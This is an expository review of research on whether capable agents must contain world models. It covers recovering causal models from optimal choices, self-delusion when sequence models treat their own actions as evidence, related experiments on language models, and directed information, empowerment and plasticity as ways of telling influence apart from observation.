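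The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate.

The experiment is weaker evidence that agents need world models than it may seem, because the researchers built one into every agent. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The recovery method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that the method can infer a model from choices alone. To find out whether agents acquire models without being designed to, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with agents that have no explicit model.

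### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always observes the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" will succeed half the time if it then carries out its choice well. The best possible success rate is at most 100%, so this agent always achieves at least half of it. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5, yet its choices reveal nothing about the heater. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can be recovered from any agent with a failure rate below 0.5, even if the agent randomizes.

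Strangely, the extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts, and no other strategy would give it a better chance of success. It needs to know the odds only for its first choice. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to observations, because an agent that can't tell states apart could then be optimal without knowing the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The theorem therefore shows that such an agent must know certain odds, but not that it can find its way around.

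Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original proof requires an agent to be good at goals like "at most seven successes in ten attempts", which many different sequences satisfy. Cifuentes's goals have only two alternatives, such as lighting the heater three times in a row or failing to light it five times in a row. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

Nayebi's treatment of hidden states gives a clearer reason for an agent to keep a record of its past. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat must bet on whether the next reading will be higher. The thermostat should bet yes if the room has been warming steadily and no if it has been cooling. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories has to treat them alike, so it will bet wrongly after at least one of them. Nayebi proves that an agent with few enough losses can't confuse histories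 that call for opposite, confident bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes this further by giving the agent only its own trajectory, so any knowledge it has of its world must be in its memory.

Order matters for performance here because a thermostat that stored the same readings without their order couldn't tell a warming room from a cooling one. But a thermostat could make these bets without ever controlling the heater, so the need for an ordered memory comes from prediction rather than from acting.

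### One decision under many conditions

An earlier theorem derives a world model without requiring many steps. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that make a single decision, which affects their payoff but nothing else that matters to the payoff. This excludes ordinary sequential control, in which an action changes the state and the state then affects the reward.

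Instead, the environment varies. An intervention changes a variable from outside. The simplest kind sets the variable to a fixed value, so its usual causes no longer affect it. The agent knows which intervention has taken place and must decide well without practice under the new conditions.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. Suppose half of all untreated patients have a disease, and the doctor should label a patient high-risk if the chance of disease is above 20%. If the treatment cures a fraction q of cases, the chance that a treated patient has the disease is 0.5 × (1 − q). A good doctor will stop using the label once q passes 60%. An observer who knows the 20% threshold can calculate the original rate of disease from that switching point by dividing 0.2 by 0.4, the fraction of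 cases left uncured, to get 0.5. If a different treatment removes some other condition and this also moves the switching point, the other condition must affect the disease.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this type, the optimal decisions under every mixture of such interventions determine a complete causal model of whatever influences the payoff, including the directions of cause and effect and the probabilities. ("Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the payoff but not its average.) If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

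The doctor makes one decision per patient and has no influence on the disease, yet needs a causal model. This is a serious problem for treating the many-step theorem as evidence that world models come from acting over time. In one respect, the doctor needs to know more than an agent with many deep goals. Richens and colleagues point out that when two features of the state occur together, the transition probabilities usually fit either direction of causation between them. An agent can pursue many goals in one environment without finding out which direction is right, but it has to find out if it must cope with interventions on each feature.

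The requirement is demanding because the doctor has to do well under interventions on every relevant variable. Real agents cope with fewer changes, so Richens and Everitt expect them to have less complete models. Richens and Everitt also expected the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended it to sequential problems of that kind.

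A variety of choices can replace depth, even in a single environment with an agent that looks only one step ahead. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. Suppose the thermostat makes ten choices between betting that the heater will light and taking a ticket, with the ticket's chance of winning rising from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 percentage points. If the heater lights 70% of the time, an optimal agent will choose the bet over seven of the ten tickets, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the heater's probability of lighting. An estimate made this way from an optimal agent's choices is never off by more than 0.05. For a probability of 0.5, the many-step theorem needs a depth of 201 to guarantee the same accuracy.

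A single even bet would reveal only whether the heater lights more than half the time. This is why myopic agents don't need a world model. Their goals require them to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Counting successes over many attempts makes the exact probability matter, and so does using lottery tickets.

### Why not a table?

The theorems don't specify what form the model takes inside the agent. A huge table listing a suitable action for every goal and history would satisfy them, because an observer could extract the probabilities from it, even though no part of the table would predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, and that the agent might not use that model to plan.

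Ruthenis, in *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, gives a reason to expect more than a lookup table. He imagines an agent with limited memory that stores examples of situations and good responses to them, spread as widely as possible. He assumes that the more alike two situations are, the more likely an action that works in one will work in the other. The agent can then handle a new situation by looking up similar ones or blending their responses. This fails if new situations are usually too different from every stored example. Training or evolution would then favour agents that work out what state the world is in and calculate a response to it.

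The argument depends on a measure of how alike two situations are, and Ruthenis says he doesn't know what the right measure is. Physical similarity is a poor one, because shuffling all the distant galaxies would change the universe enormously while changing almost nothing about what anyone on Earth should do. He also doesn't claim that the agent would search for actions that achieve a goal, because it might calculate its response more directly. So the post supports only the weakest kind of necessity, in which selection tends to favour world models.

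It requires novel situations, which can arise without a long sequence of actions. But the number of novel situations grows very quickly as sequences get longer. The two-action problem that had 341 histories at five steps has about 370 billion at 20, far too many to store individually. Acting over time may favour world models mainly because it produces so many unfamiliar situations.

### A model of actions without a model of the agent

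Transition probabilities contain a basic version of the self/other distinction, since the thermostat's command changes the probabilities for the indoor reading but not for the outdoor one. An agent with an accurate model of these probabilities has the information to work out what it can influence, at least on average.

Even an agent with a perfect model of the transition probabilities may be unable to tell what it caused on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves this with two machines, which we can picture as lamps with a button and a hidden coin that is flipped at every step. The first lamp lights whenever the coin lands heads, and its button does nothing. The second works the same way unless the agent presses the button, which makes the lamp light on tails instead. Both lamps light half the time whether or not the agent presses the button, so their transition probabilities are identical.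 But if the agent presses the button and the lamp lights, the first lamp would have lit anyway, while the second would have stayed dark without the press.

None of the theorems requires the agent to represent itself. Their setup specifies in advance which signals are actions, so the agent never has to discover the boundary between itself and the world. If a robot's arm and battery are part of the state, its world model has to predict them, but it can treat them like a chair or a door. The model also predicts what will follow a given action, so it does not have to predict which action the agent will choose or represent how the agent chooses.

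## What goes wrong when a learner treats its own actions as evidence?

Unlike a world model, a sequence model (such as a language model) predicts every entry in a sequence, including the actions. If the sequences record an expert's behavior, the model can act by predicting the expert's next action and taking it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this way of acting can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly.

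### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O what is inside it. The learner has records of only A and O from many of the expert's games, and O is a prize in every record.

The learner predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the learner gives each box a probability of ½. If the expert opens box 1, the learner can infer that the prize is there, because the expert never opens the wrong box. The learner then predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

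Now the learner has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is and its prediction of the expert's choice is evenly split, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it adds this choice to the record as though the expert had made it, it will again infer that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

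The mistake is to use conditioning, which restricts attention to the recorded cases in which A was 1:

P(prize | A = 1) = P(prize | θ = 1, A = 1) × P(θ = 1 | A = 1) + P(prize | θ = 2, A = 1) × P(θ = 2 | A = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

In all of those cases the prize was in box 1, because the expert's knowledge of θ determined A. The learner's choice was an intervention, with no such cause. The do-operator, written do(A = 1), marks this difference. Setting A from outside gives no information about where the prize already was, so P(θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) is still ½, and

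P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The second calculation gives the learner's real chance of a prize. The two answers differ because θ is a confounder, a common cause of the expert's action and its result.

The error can also make the learner's next update impossible. Suppose box 1 contains the frog. A learner that conditioned on its choice gave this outcome a probability of zero, so to update its beliefs it has to divide zero by zero. A learner that treated the choice as an intervention learns nothing from the choice itself, but can infer from the frog that the prize is in box 2.

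### When the error does not arise

If the learner can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action adds no information about θ. The same is true if the learner can infer θ from its other observations, for instance if the frog croaks before anyone opens a box. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical domains for this reason. The error also disappears if the expert's choices don't depend on θ. If the expert opened boxes at random, half the recorded games would end with a frog, and conditioning on those records would give ½.

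The order of causes matters too. In a different game, an assistant might wait for the player to name a box and then put the prize in it. The player's choice would then fix θ, so P(prize | do(A = 1)) would be 1 and the learner would be right to be certain. But the records from this game would be identical to the expert's records in the original one, so the learner could not tell the two games apart from any number of records. It also needs some knowledge of the causal structure.

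Conventional controllers avoid the problem by design. An engineer who writes a thermostat's equations treats the command as an input that selects which equation applies. The command has no probability of its own, so the controller cannot condition on it as evidence. Ortega and colleagues also see a parallel in efference copies, which let an animal's sensory system account for its own motor commands.

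A learner therefore needs a self/other distinction only when it uses one model both to predict another agent's actions and to choose its own, and that other agent's actions depended on something the learner can't observe. Even then, the learner only needs to know which entries in the history are its own actions, and a designer can supply that information.

### Repeated choices

The correct rule for a sequence is to choose the next action from

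P(A(t+1) | do(a(1)), …, do(a(t)), o(1), …, o(t))

The learner updates its beliefs about θ from past observations, including the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose those actions. One way to follow this rule is to sample a value of θ from its current beliefs and do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, an established method for bandit problems.

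Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a bandit with five arms, one of which pays 75% of the time while the others each pay 25% of the time. The expert, unlike the learner, knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time.

A little arithmetic shows what conditioning does here. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so a learner that mistakes its own pull for the expert's will multiply the odds in favour of that arm by six. The result then multiplies the odds by 3 if the arm pays and by ⅓ if it does not:

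| Result of the pull | Change in the odds, conditioning | Change in the odds, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | × 18 | × 3 |
| Does not pay | × 2 | × ⅓ |

When the learner conditions on its own actions, even a failure doubles the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best. The learner can therefore lose repeatedly on the same arm and become steadily more confident in it.

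In one run with conditioning, the learner pulled a bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and got five rewards. In another it settled mostly on a different bad arm, and in the third it found the best one. With intervention, the learner chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds in all three runs. Three runs per method illustrate the calculation but are too few to show how often the error occurs.

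Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested this by varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong, averaging 100 trials of 2,000 steps for each setting. The intervening learner matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The conditioning learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked an arm at random and never switched, so it was right in only a fifth of the trials. A slight change in either error rate could change which of these outcomes occurred.

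With the expert described above, the two effects of an unsuccessful pull on the learner's odds cancel out when the feedback is wrong one time in seven. The learner can escape from a bad arm if the feedback is more reliable than that, or if the expert is worse, because a worse expert's choices are weaker evidence. If the expert pulled the best arm only 40% of the time and each other arm 15% of the time, a learner that mistook its own pull for the expert's would multiply its odds by 2.7 instead of six, and an unsuccessful pull would lower the odds overall.

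Swamy and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, while in one task the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A memory of the last five steps should help make up for the missing information, but it made an imitator that learned only from the expert's records perform worse, because the imitator tended to repeat its own past actions. Imitators that practised the task themselves and got the expert's corrections did not have this problem, and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the memory than without it. Each result averages only four runs. An ordered history can therefore make a learner perform worse if it misinterprets its own actions in that history.

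### Factual and counterfactual error signals

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a learner that gets this right without performing the causal calculation itself. At the start of each training game, the designer picks θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the learner. From then on, the learner receives two kinds of error signal:

- **Factual:** when an observation is due, the learner predicts it and then gets a penalty that depends on how little probability it gave to what actually occurred.
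- **Counterfactual:** when an action is due, the learner predicts what the expert would do and then takes an action of its own. The expert names the action it would have taken, and the learner gets a penalty that depends on how little probability it gave to that one. The game continues from the learner's action, so the expert's action never happens.

This works because the actions in the history are the learner's own. It chose them without knowing θ, so they carry no information about θ beyond what earlier observations had already revealed. In the prize-or-frog game, its first choice is right half the time, so ordinary training on the results teaches it to predict a prize with probability ½. If the game allows a second try, the expert's corrections after each frog teach it to switch boxes.

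The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can comment on situations the learner created. If the learner has only recorded games, it can't continue once its action differs from the recorded one, because the record doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to another record that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, since θ may have been different in that game. More data can't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes such assumptions. It separates hidden causes the expert could observe from those it could not, and uses the earlier steps of each record to infer the first kind and correct for the second.

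In a game with fixed turns, an entry's position shows whether it is an action or an observation. In a conversation, either party might produce the next word, so the self/other distinction has to be part of the input. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word x and its intervened version do(x) as different symbols. This raises the number of possible histories of three binary symbols from 8 to 64.

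### Misjudging one's own future actions

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a second error, called predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden cause in this error is the policy that will choose the later actions, rather than a fact about the world.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from records of players who choose at random. To turn it into a player, its designer conditions it on winning, so that it chooses as the winners did.

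Random players who open with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they need two more diamonds, while those who open with a heart win half the time. One in three winners therefore opened with a diamond, and the model does so at the same rate. But every winner who opened with a diamond then played two more, so the model would do the same after that opening and be certain to win. It usually passes up the best opening because random players who chose it usually failed to play the two diamonds they still needed.

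Douglas and colleagues propose further training on the model's own games. Each round of retraining, followed by conditioning on a win, doubles the odds of opening with a diamond:

| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
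| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process with a finite number of steps, states and actions, if the reward is all or nothing and comes at the end. The original players must also have had some chance of taking every action in every state, because the model can't learn from wins that never occur.

Their test on noughts and crosses gives the theory partial support. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and played it against a random opponent. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, its average score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. But measured incoherence fell after the first round and rose after the second. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a fall only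 in the long run, but it leaves open whether the better scores came from less incoherence.

This error comes closer than the prize-or-frog problem to showing that an agent needs to know about itself, because the model mispredicts its own later actions. But fixing the error does not require a self-model. Retraining replaces the random players' games with the model's own, so a prediction about the average player in the data becomes a prediction about the model.

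### Retraining with and without feedback

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining can also correct self-delusion. If the prize-or-frog learner plays many games and then trains on what it actually found, half its records will contain a frog, and conditioning on them will give the correct answer of ½, without the learner ever having to see θ. But if the learner records its own predictions instead of the results, every record will contain a prize, and retraining will reinforce the delusion.

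One experiment tested the fix on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and so never had to try a second combination. When the model played, it guessed the last five settings and predicted that the lock would open. After it trained on its own attempts, labelled with their real outcomes, a measure of the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mostly made the model better at judging whether it had succeeded.

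In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, Esanu interprets self-delusion through Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Someone who copies a rule-follower's actions is not yet following the rule, because the copier lacks the reasons behind them. In Esanu's example, an agent learns from people who call the firefighters only when there is a fire. It then calls them whether or not there is a fire, and expects each call to put one out. Esanu suggests that language models could drift in this way towards a weak form of private language, and that retraining on their own text makes the drift worse. Retraining does make it worse when nobody checks the text against the world, but Douglas and colleagues' result shows that this does not hold for retraining in general.

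### Evidence from language models

Both errors began as predictions about language models. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper, then treats its own guess as evidence and repeats it with confidence. More recent experiments have looked for related behaviour in real models.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma2 models a text version of a ten-armed bandit task. They filled the history with random actions and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent past action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the repetition comes from training on other people's text, where past actions predict the next one well. Reinforcement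 learning on the models' own choices cut repetition from 70% to 35% when the action had appeared only a few times, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions.

The larger model had a different weakness. It settled on the best arm it had found so far and left others untried. Training on rewards may not fix this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandits earned more overall but abandoned the best arm more often than they had before training.

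Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and replaced some of the earlier answers in each model's history with wrong ones. They scored each new step separately, so an old mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step, even models with over 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and deleting the history also helped models that did not reason.

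This error may be closer to predictor-policy incoherence. It was not the prize-or-frog error, because the list was in plain view. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues its context in the most likely way, so it drifts towards a personality that makes errors. On that interpretation, the hidden cause is the competence of whoever wrote the earlier answers. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the difficulty of each step matters, since a counter that only went up by one stayed correct where the running total failed.

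Models also often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same errors come from outside (*Self-Correction Bench*, 2025). This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the figure comes from 14 open-source models that do not reason before answering. So these models do respond to whether text is their own, but in an unhelpful way. Inserting a word that signals second thoughts reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the cause seems to be habit rather than inability.

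These experiments show that some models rely too heavily on their own past outputs, and that reasoning and training with real feedback can reduce this. They do not show how often self-delusion in the strict sense occurs, because none of them tests whether a model treats its own guess as evidence about a fact that was hidden from it but known to the people who wrote the training data.

However, the conditions for it still exist in training. Developers often train a student model to imitate a teacher that has extra information, such as the solution to a problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the extra information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will have in use, and harmful if the student has to assume it. In one set of experiments it describes, giving the teacher such information reduced reasoning models' scores by up to 17%.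 *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can suppress expressions of uncertainty and so increase the risk of confident wrong answers. A learner that copied the prize-or-frog expert would have the same fault, because the expert's records contain no examples of acting without knowing where the prize is.

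## What does time order add to the difference between influencing and observing?

In the formalism of Abel and colleagues, agents and environments are symmetrical, so swapping actions and observations turns each into the other. A learner therefore needs more than their definitions to separate what it influences from what it only observes, and the order of events is the obvious candidate to add.

### One log, three explanations

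Suppose a device either beeps or stays silent in each round, and a lamp beside it is either on or off. The beep is the device's action and the lamp is its observation. Someone keeps a log with one row per round, noting only whether the device beeped and whether the lamp came on. In half the rows both happened, and in the other half neither did. At least three arrangements would produce this log:

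- The lamp is sound-activated. The device beeps at random in half the rounds, and each beep turns on the lamp.
- The device is light-sensitive. The lamp comes on at random in half the rounds, and the device beeps whenever it detects the light.
- The power supply is faulty. In half the rounds a surge makes the device beep at once and turns on the lamp a second later.

The usual measure of how closely two things are related is mutual information. Write H(O) for the uncertainty about the lamp in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and H(O | A) for the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the device beeped:

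I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A) = H(A) − H(A | O)

The mutual information in the log is 1 bit in all three arrangements. It is the same in both directions because the lamp and the beep predict each other equally well. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, quotes the information theorist James Massey: "statistical dependence, unlike causality, has no inherent directivity." Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, calls this the symmetry puzzle. If mutual information measured the flow from a sender to a receiver, an equal amount would have to flow back, through what Ay calls a "ghost" channel that does not exist.

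### Directed information

Adding times to the log distinguishes the sound-activated lamp from the light-sensitive device, because the beep comes before the light in the first arrangement and after it in the second. Directed information formalizes this distinction. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who began measuring the two directions of a conversation separately in the 1960s and applied his measures to a pair of monkeys. Massey gave the idea its present form in 1990.

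Number the events so that action A₁ comes before observation O₁, which comes before A₂, and so on up to n. Then

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 2 to n

Each term in the first sum measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, once all the earlier observations are known. The second sum does the same for the next action, with the roles of actions and observations swapped. With the sound-activated lamp, each round adds 1 bit to I(A → O) and nothing to I(O → A). The reverse is true of the light-sensitive device.

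The two directions always add up to the mutual information:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

This is the conservation law of directed information. Every bit that actions and observations share counts towards exactly one direction, and the order of events determines which. In an example from Tsur and colleagues, X is a series of n coin tosses, and each entry of a second series Y is the next entry of X. Y is copied from X, but each toss they share appears in Y one step before it appears in X. The directed information is therefore zero from X to Y and n − 1 bits from Y to X.

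Time order does not break the symmetry that Abel and colleagues noticed. If we treat the lamp as the agent and the beeping device as its environment, the two figures swap. The order of events can distinguish influencing from being influenced once we have decided which side is the agent, but it doesn't help us make that decision.

### Empowerment and plasticity

Empowerment is the most that an agent's actions could affect its later observations. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. For a single step, empowerment is

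max I(A; O), over all ways of choosing the action at random

In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. If an agent in a maze can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, it has log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits in the open and log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits in a corner, where walls block two of the moves.

Taking the maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions makes a difference. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses evenly among all 100, the mutual information between its actions and their results is only about 0.08 bits. If it produces each of the two effects half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

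For many steps with feedback, Abel and colleagues follow earlier work in using directed information, and they define plasticity as its mirror image:

Empowerment = max I(A → O), over a set of possible agents in one environment

Plasticity = max I(O → A), over a set of possible environments for one agent

For any agent and environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In two-player poker, each player is the other's environment, so the amount Alice's play responds to Bob is the amount Bob influences Alice.

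Empowerment is a maximum over policies, so it describes what an agent could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses it to score a person's position in a world shared with a robot, and stresses that the policy that achieves the maximum does not predict how the person will behave.

The difference between potential and actual influence applies even to the thermostat. Under the 19-degree rule, I(A → O) is zero because the readings already reveal the commands, which is also why Ye's "agency gain" was zero. The thermostat has empowerment only if we include other policies it could have followed, some of which would turn the heater on at unexpected times.

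Abel and colleagues prove that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its own past actions already determine everything it will observe. A thermostat in perfectly predictable weather would have no plasticity, however reliably it responded to its thermometer. They defend this result by arguing that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so there was nothing for the agent to respond to. They also suggest an alternative, which is to measure how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs. But their proposed test of agency requires both plasticity and empowerment to be above zero, so whether the thermostat passes depends on which policies and which kinds of weather we allow.

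### The tension between the two

If we look at one agent in one environment, the conservation law limits how much of both quantities it can have. Over n rounds, with k standing for the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller,

I(A → O) + I(O → A) = I(A; O) ≤ n × log₂ k

(Abel and colleagues write the length of a window from a to b as b − a, which would make the limit zero for a single round. Counting both ends gives the limit above.)

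The beeping device has two actions and two observations, so the limit is 1 bit per round. The device uses the whole bit to influence the lamp when the lamp is sound-activated, and to respond to the lamp when the device is light-sensitive. Abel and colleagues prove with a similar copying agent that the limit can be reached, and conclude that an agent cannot maximize its plasticity and its empowerment at the same time.

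A mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever, illustrates the difference between influencing and observing. In the room at the left end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn the most from watching it. In the room at the right end, the mouse fully controls the light and learns nothing from it. The rooms in between allow some of both, but influence falls quickly as the lever becomes less reliable. If the lever in the middle room works half the time and a coin toss sets the light otherwise, the light matches the mouse's choice three times out of four, which amounts to only 0.19 bits of influence per round.

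The theorem is weaker than the word "tension" suggests. It limits the sum of the two quantities, so it forces a trade-off only on agents close to the limit. An agent that ignores its observations and whose actions have no effect can increase both. The limit also applies only when both are measured over the same actions and observations, and Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

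*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how to find policies with high plasticity, and its results show what an agent gives up by pursuing only plasticity. In a larger grid world, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action sent it to a random square, and it chose the random room. In a test with two states and two actions, the policy ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. The agent could still influence its environment, since in one of the two states its action fully determines where it goes next. But the policy always picks the same action there, so empowerment doesn't capture that influence, just as it didn't capture the thermostat's.

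### When the order misleads

With the faulty power supply, the beep comes before the lamp in every round. The directed information is 1 bit from the action to the observation and zero in the other direction, as with the sound-activated lamp. But if someone set off the beep with a test button, the lamp would not respond. The surge is a hidden common cause of both events, and we can't detect it from their timestamps.

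This case cannot arise in the formalism of Abel and colleagues, where an agent's action depends only on the history and the agent's own randomness. A surge could affect the action only by first appearing as an observation. In real records, actions can also depend on facts that were not recorded. In the prize-or-frog problem, for example, the expert acted on a fact that was missing from the learner's record.

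A measure based on prediction can also miss influence. Ay describes two variables, X and Y, that are each either +1 or −1. At every step, both take the opposite of Y's present value. Y alone determines X's next value, so its influence on X is maximal. But X and Y are always equal, so X's next value can be predicted from X's past without Y. The transfer entropy from Y to X, which is closely related to directed information but counts only past values, is therefore zero.

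Raginsky connects directed information to the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening on it. If the log contains everything that matters, I(O → A) is the average gap in bits between what an observer infers from the actions and what would follow if someone set those actions from outside. With the light-sensitive device, an observer who hears a beep can be sure that the lamp is on, but someone who causes the beep by pressing the test button learns nothing about the lamp. The gap is 1 bit, which is also the device's plasticity in that environment. For the sound-activated lamp, the gap is zero.

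So if there are no hidden causes, the plasticity of whoever produced a record measures how wrong a learner would be to interpret its own actions the way it interprets the recorded ones. With the faulty power supply, the surge is a hidden cause, and the formula gives a gap of zero when the real gap is 1 bit. Raginsky's more general version gives the right answer, but only if the person using it already knows about the surge and has included it in a causal diagram.

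### Varying the action independently

Salge and colleagues point out that data on actions and observations can reveal an agent's empowerment only if we can rule out both a common cause and an influence running backwards from the observation. The most direct way is to let a separate coin decide when the device beeps:

| Arrangement | Mutual information in the original log | I(A → O) | I(O → A) | How often the lamp matches the beep if a coin decides |
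|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-activated lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Always |
| Light-sensitive device | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Half the time |
| Faulty power supply | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | Half the time |

Ten rounds are usually enough. If the beep has no effect on the lamp, the chance that they match ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

The coin also makes the timestamps unnecessary. Neither the lamp nor the surge can affect a coin toss, so if beeps and lamp still match in the new log, the beeps must be influencing the lamp, whether or not anyone noted the times. We could even infer from an undated log that the beep came first, which is a small case of recovering time order from causal structure. (All this assumes that nobody removes rows selectively. Someone who deleted every row in which the beep and the lamp disagreed would create a perfect match out of nothing.)

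Raginsky shows that a learner can sometimes do without the coin by observing whatever directly causes the action. Suppose the device beeps in 80% of the rounds with a surge and 20% of the rounds without one, while the lamp comes on only when there is a surge, and always then. In the plain log, the lamp is on in 80% of the rounds with a beep and 20% of those without, so the beep seems to have a strong effect on the lamp. If the log also records the surges, the apparent effect disappears, because the lamp is always on in rounds with a surge and always off in the others, whether or not the device beeps.

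This works only because the device sometimes fails to follow the surge. If it beeped in every surge and at no other time, there would be no rounds with a surge but no beep to use for comparison. Someone also has to know that surges are worth recording. The learner needs some variation in its actions that is unrelated to the other causes of what it observes, and an ordered history does not guarantee this.

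### An experiment without a stream of experience

An engineer can test heaters the way medical researchers test drugs, by choosing at random which rooms to heat and comparing them with the rest. Suppose there are 200 identical rooms, some of which get more sun than others. The engineer tosses a coin for each room to decide whether to turn its heater on, and an hour later reads each thermometer once. The heated rooms are 2 degrees warmer on average. If temperatures within each group typically vary by 1.5 degrees, chance would usually shift this difference by only about 0.2 degrees, so the engineer can be confident that the heaters work.

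Each room in this trial has a history of only one command and one reading. The engineer can analyse the rooms in any order, or give the results to someone who has never operated a heater. The trial comes close to Raginsky's ideal experiment, in which the experimenter disconnects a variable from everything that normally influences it, forces it to take certain values and measures what follows. The trial shows that telling influence from coincidence does not require a continuous stream of experience.

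The trial does need time in one respect, because the reading has to come after the command. A mistake in this order would do limited harm. If the engineer read the thermometers before the heaters had any effect, the trial would tend to show no difference, and it would not point to a cause that didn't exist.

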